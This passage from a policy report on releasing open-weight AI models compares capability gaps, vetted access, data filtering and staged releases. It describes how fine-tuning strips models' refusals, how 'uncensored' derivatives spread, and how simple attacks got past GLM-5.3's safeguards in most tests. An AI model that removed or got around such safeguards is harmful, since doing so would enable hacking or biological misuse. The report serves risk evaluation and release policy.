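*R* is a forecast, but developers can base it on how long open models have taken to catch up in the past. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model equalled or exceeded an open model's score on a general index and the day the open model's weights came out. Several leading open models were two to six months behind by this measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of them, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 175 days behind in December.

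*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, by date. Its general estimate for 2026 uses an index that combines many tests. The best open models trailed by eight points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* separately compares hacking skills. Mozilla measured how long a task open and closed models can complete.

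| Source and date | What they compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 2 to 6 |

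If *R* is between two and seven months, a six-month delay gains two to six months. The estimates don't show a steady trend. AISI's estimate of the gap for hacking had fallen below its 2025 estimate of six to ten months, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap was slightly wider in 2026 than in late 2025. The gap also shrinks and grows as each side releases new models, so a developer would do better to plan with a range than with an average.

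The gap between closed and open models depends on the ability being measured, even for the same open model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open model performed about as well on new hacking tests as a closed one from June. That is a gap of about five months, compared with Raschka's figure of two months for general ability. A developer worried about hacking should use the five-month figure.

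None of these figures covers images, video or voices. For voice cloning, the three public successors described earlier took between five and 16 months. The figures are also of little use to a company that already leads in open models. It would have to estimate when the next open developer will catch up, and it can't do that from a gap measured from its own releases.

*R* could be longer than the table suggests for two other reasons. First, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached a score privately before releasing a model, so the gap measured from the day they finished it may be wider. Second, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models within a year. An abuser who wants to work in private on a home computer may therefore wait closer to a year than four months for an equally good model.

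An open model may also be much cheaper to use once it arrives. In AISI's tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $0.28 per hacking task, compared with $12.50 for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that both always solved. An attacker could therefore afford about 45 times as many attempts for the same money, so misuse of the open model may be larger than use of the closed model suggests.

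### Vetted access and internal reviews in 2026

The largest American companies now use parts of this procedure, but mostly for models whose weights they keep private. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is available to everybody and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Claude Mythos.

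This arrangement is closer to structured access than to staged release, because vetted users and the public can use the model at the same time and neither group gets the weights. It avoids the weakness of GPT-2's staged release, which left everyone outside a few institutions with a worse model. A hospital researcher can apply for help with biology that Anthropic withholds from unvetted users, and ordinary customers still get a strong model for other work. Its success depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants and how well approved users guard their accounts.

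OpenAI has added checks before the public sees a model. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. This is a stricter standard than OpenAI applied to GPT-2, when it went ahead partly because it had found little misuse, since a safety case requires positive reasons to think a step is safe.

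Developers of open models also stage their releases, though sometimes only briefly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. In a few weeks, a developer can find obvious faults in a service, but can hardly learn what people would do with a fine-tuning service and then repair the model.

### Power, exclusion and empty tests

Staged release leaves a few companies to decide who may use a powerful model and for what. Solaiman points out that these companies are often concentrated in Western countries, while people around the world use their systems and disagree about what is acceptable. A filter may also be unable to tell nudity from sex.

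Shevlane replies that publishing a model spreads the freedom to use it, not power over how others use it. A woman whose classmates have used a model to make a fake nude from her photograph can download the model too, but that gives her no say over how they use it. He also doubts that wide access mainly helps the weak. If anybody could buy handcuffs, the police would still have the authority to make arrests, and an employee who can download surveillance software can't install it on the boss's computer.

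That reply works well for abuse victims but less well for the illustrator from the beginning, who never wanted power over other people. She wanted to work without a company's permission, which a hosted service can't offer. Shevlane proposes to limit the companies' power by having governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. That could work, but regulators would need the legal authority, and Ofcom found that it couldn't investigate the images made by the standalone Grok service.

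Vetting can also shut out people with good reasons to use a model. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone described researchers checking applicants through "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". A self-taught researcher with no institution might fail such a check where a professor at a famous university would probably pass. Some research, including part of AISI's own safety work, also requires access to the weights themselves. Shevlane suggests that outsiders could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and get back only the results. This suits a planned experiment better than open-ended exploration, where each question depends on the last result.

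A small developer like Jemine, who put his voice-cloning models online as a student, could hardly have paid for servers, moderators and a fine-tuning service. Shevlane proposes a shared hub that would run many developers' models and employ experts to decide who can do what with them. To replace the developer's own checks, the hub would need to do much better than Hugging Face has with its Spaces.

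For abusive images, the most important objection to staged release is that a developer can go through the stages without looking for misuse, as reportedly happened with Stable Diffusion's beta test. The leak also cut the hosted stage short, though more time would have helped little if nobody was looking. A company that wants to release on schedule has a reason not to search thoroughly, and so do outside testers who fear losing their access if they publish embarrassing results.

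*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that testers no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. It also proposes that independent auditors examine a model during the staged release, while the developer can still act on what they find. If the board only chose the testers, the tests would be more honest, but the developer could still ignore the results. To prevent that, the board would also need the power to delay the next stage.

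## How far this evidence applies to more capable models

Most of the evidence so far is about models that make pictures, video or speech. The open models that now worry governments most can find flaws in software and answer expert questions about biology. They may not spread into misuse tools in the same way, because some of the conditions that helped image tools spread are missing.

### What helped image tools spread

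A fake nude does harm as soon as somebody shares it, so the output is itself the harm. One person can run the model at home, and adapting it is cheap. Many people want the results, and model hosts tolerated the derivatives for years. Other kinds of misuse meet these conditions to different degrees. The ratings here are rough judgements:

| Condition | Abusive images | Scam messages | Hacking | Biological weapons |
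|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is itself the harm | Yes | Partly, since the victim has to believe it | No, but models can carry out more and more of an attack | No |
| One person can run the model | Yes | Yes | Only the weaker models | Only the weaker models |
| Adaptation is cheap | Yes | Yes | For removing refusals, less so for adding skill | For removing refusals, less so for adding skill |
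| Demand is large | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Very small |
| Hosts tolerate derivatives | For years | Often, if the model has general uses | Often, if the model has general uses | Often, if the model has general uses |

The comparison with images is weakest for biology, because someone who gets an answer from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and could fail or get caught at any step. A hacker also needs a target with an unrepaired flaw, but a model can do more of the remaining work than it can in biology. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded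 for an open model, though this doesn't show that it can complete them reliably.

The strongest open language models are also far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 1,400 gigabytes. That is the memory of almost 60 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, whereas the image generator SDXL needs a third of one such card.

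People can rent the hardware or use a company that runs the model for them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies specialising in hosting models know which ones they are running, so a developer could work with them to monitor use. Developers can't do this when someone makes images on their own computer. This opportunity may not last long for any given level of ability, because smaller models have tended to catch up within about a year.

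Low demand does not necessarily mean little harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. The harm from abusive pictures grows roughly in proportion to the number of people making them, whereas one capable group with a pathogen could do more harm than all the others who tried.

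### Unrestricted language models

As with image models, a few skilled people can supply everyone else with altered versions of more capable models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into four groups, from ordinary users up to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. An ordinary user doesn't have to alter a model, because a professional team can remove its safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download.

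People have already published such versions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) cites three "uncensored" models, all descended from DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the first unrestricted derivative appeared within 197 days. Two of the three were versions of small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Training small models this way is one way a model too large for a home computer can still influence what people run there.

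Wallace and colleagues don't estimate how many such models exist or how many people use them for crime. One of the three came from Perplexity, an AI search company, so the word "uncensored" is poor evidence of intent. It is even less informative than a sexual likeness adapter, which at least shows who might be harmed. Criminals have also used closed services. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of people misusing existing language models to write phishing messages, which trick the recipient into giving away passwords or money. As with cloned voices, investigators can seldom tell which model wrote such a message.

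### Why developers should test altered versions

Developers often report how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests. That rate is useful for a closed service, where users can only use the model as the company runs it. But someone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, and the refusal rate then shows very little about what the model can do.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested this before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss. On one biology test, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that ended the refusals and added biology practice, it scored above the experts' baseline of 20%, which testing only the release version would not have shown.

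The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, for biology, with several open models.

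| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | Little or none |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open models | Usually level or slightly ahead | Not tested |

On four outside tests, the biology version averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access. OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk is a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered versions did not reach that threshold.

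Removing gpt-oss's refusals improved its performance in biology but not in hacking, because it had never refused the hacking tests. When it failed those tests, it was mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, and training on a few hundred hacking problems didn't fix this. This was reassuring about gpt-oss, but it also meant that a later model with better general skills might become much better at hacking without any special training.

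The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it was, because Wallace and colleagues gave it harmful training and compared it with ordinary versions of the others. But they used fairly small sets of training tasks and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. The results also contributed to OpenAI's decision to release its own product, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat such tests.

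Several later works also recommend testing models after harmful fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues consider these tests necessary before an open release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends them for models used in biology. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also assumes that an attacker can train a biology model further on public data.

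In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI compared its first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 other open models. On a test of routine laboratory knowledge, with each model run at its recommended settings, Beam scored 48.5% and came eighth, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This supports the company's judgement that Beam adds little to what people can already download, at least before anyone alters it. But even the lowest of the 13 models scored 43.2%, well above the 33% needed to beat the median expert biologist. Each new model can therefore add very little risk compared with the last, even as open models as a group pass more and more expert benchmarks.

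Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that small increases between releases can add up, and asked developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. If ten successive releases were each 5% more capable than the model before, the tenth would be about 63% more capable than the original.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

Filtering training data did little to stop people from fine-tuning image generators to draw what the developers had left out, but it seems to work considerably better for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of language models' training data, then tested whether harmful fine-tuning could put the knowledge back. Tse and colleagues cite this and two related studies as evidence that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models whose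 developers try to remove knowledge after training. The filtered models did as well as others on unrelated tasks.

One likely reason for the difference is how much an attacker has to put back into the model. An image generator can learn a new face from a few dozen photographs because it can already generate faces and bodies. Expertise in virology, however, consists of many facts and techniques that depend on each other. An attacker would have to collect suitable text and know enough to judge it, which is hardest for the people who most need the model's help.

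But the filter has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets and filtered out some hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. A model can probably still learn a fact when only half the documents that contain it are removed.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text from a search tool or a user's files, according to Tse and colleagues. This is a serious gap, because web browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement in OpenAI's altered biology model. A filter therefore protects best when the knowledge is hard to find online, and least when somebody already has the right documents and needs help understanding them.

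The phrase "unrelated tasks" also excludes the work of scientists who study dangerous diseases for good reasons. Filtering would deny them some of the same help it denies an attacker, although a company could offer them an unfiltered model through a closed service.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its twelve days

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. On 23 October 2026 it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training, after removing material about cyberattacks from that training. It also tested a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test on real software flaws:

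| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters more to an attacker who needs one particular attack to work.

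Moonshot said it didn't want to extend what freely available models can do, and by this measure it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's. The uncut version would have scored highest among the open models on the list. But the released model solved well over twice as many tasks as K3.

Hacking ability evidently comes mostly from being good at software in general. A model that can read a large program, form a theory about a fault and test it has most of what it needs to exploit the fault. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss failed at hacking for general reasons. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines includes research on whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence in its plan for releasing models. Moonshot's numbers suggest this separation will be harder for hacking than for biology, where a developer can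 leave out a subject that most programmers never need.

The uncut version is also a useful stand-in for a harmful derivative. An attacker with good training material might bring the released model back to around 90%, and perhaps further with methods Moonshot didn't try. A figure closer to 90% than to 81% is therefore a better basis for judging whether the release was safe.

K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's apps and API for 12 days before its weights became public on 4 November. In that time, the company could have counted attempts to use the model for hacking, found common ways around its refusals, and noticed obvious faults. Outsiders could try the service, but Maier points out that they could not check Moonshot's figures until the weights came out. Nobody could yet see what outsiders would build from the model, because they didn't have the weights.

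Twelve days is also too short to reliably detect uncommon incidents. Even if Moonshot could recognise every serious incident and saw none, it could rule out only rates above about one every four days, or 90 a year, with 95% confidence. This assumes that incidents happen independently and at a steady rate. An incident that happens about once a year would have only a 3% chance of occurring in those twelve days.

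On launch day, Moonshot also promised on the Kimi website to release the weights "by Nov 4". The company could still have postponed the release if it had found a serious problem, but only by breaking a public promise. Under the simple model of delay, the wait itself could prevent at most 12 days of misuse.

### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

Short release stages are more useful when misuse is common. Misuse of Stable Diffusion was visible within days, and Stability AI responded within three months by filtering the training data for version 2. The people in the pictures were harmed, but each incident was small enough for society to learn from the early ones before misuse became far more widespread.

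Developers can't learn about a rare, very large harm by releasing a model and watching what happens. If a release added a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills many people, there would be about a 90% chance of no such attack for ten years, and the release would look like a success all that time. If the attack did happen, the developer could not recall the weights, and open models would probably be much more capable by then.

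If no misuse is seen after a model's release, that is good evidence that the model poses little risk of scams, weaker evidence for large cyberattacks, and almost no evidence for biological weapons. For biological weapons, developers have to rely mostly on what they can measure before release, so testing versions fine-tuned to cause harm matters more than running a monitored service. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because developers lose the usual controls once they release the weights.

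Most of the questions in OpenAI's biology tests were harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon, and a good score doesn't show that a beginner could complete those steps in a laboratory. A developer that stops a release because of such a test may be giving up real benefits to prevent harm that would never have happened. People would know fairly soon after the release of an image model whether it caused the harm they feared, but they could disagree about the biology risk for decades without evidence to show who was right.

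Hacking falls somewhere in between. Most break-ins affect one organisation, and investigators can learn from them. But one flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organisations at once, so early incidents may give little warning of the largest ones.

### Open models for defence

Defenders can use the same hacking ability to find and repair flaws. Z.AI used GLM-5.3 to examine 269 software projects and found 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the vulnerabilities were about 40 years old. A model that makes nude images offers no comparable benefit, so the case for releasing a hacking-capable model is much stronger than the case for releasing an image model that makes NCII easily.

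Open weights also help defenders that a vetted access scheme may leave out, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems and depend less on a few suppliers.

The order in which people get access still matters. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that can build complete software attacks, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judged that GLM-5.3, an open model, had strong abilities of the same kind.

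Z.AI also released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, and the weights came last. They present this as a good example, but some of them work for Z.AI. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so its researchers also have an interest in the results.

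Both accounts can be right. The stages gave defenders some time, but they didn't produce lasting safeguards, and anyone with the weights could have removed better ones. Z.AI's staged release therefore helped mainly through the repairs that defenders completed before the weights came out. Once a flaw is found, somebody has to write the repair and everyone who uses the software has to install it, because an attacker can still exploit the flaw at any organisation that hasn't.

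Defenders against biological attacks have no equivalent of a software update that reaches millions of machines overnight. One of the closest substitutes is for DNA synthesis companies to check each order for dangerous sequences before shipping it. These checks work regardless of which model, if any, the customer used.
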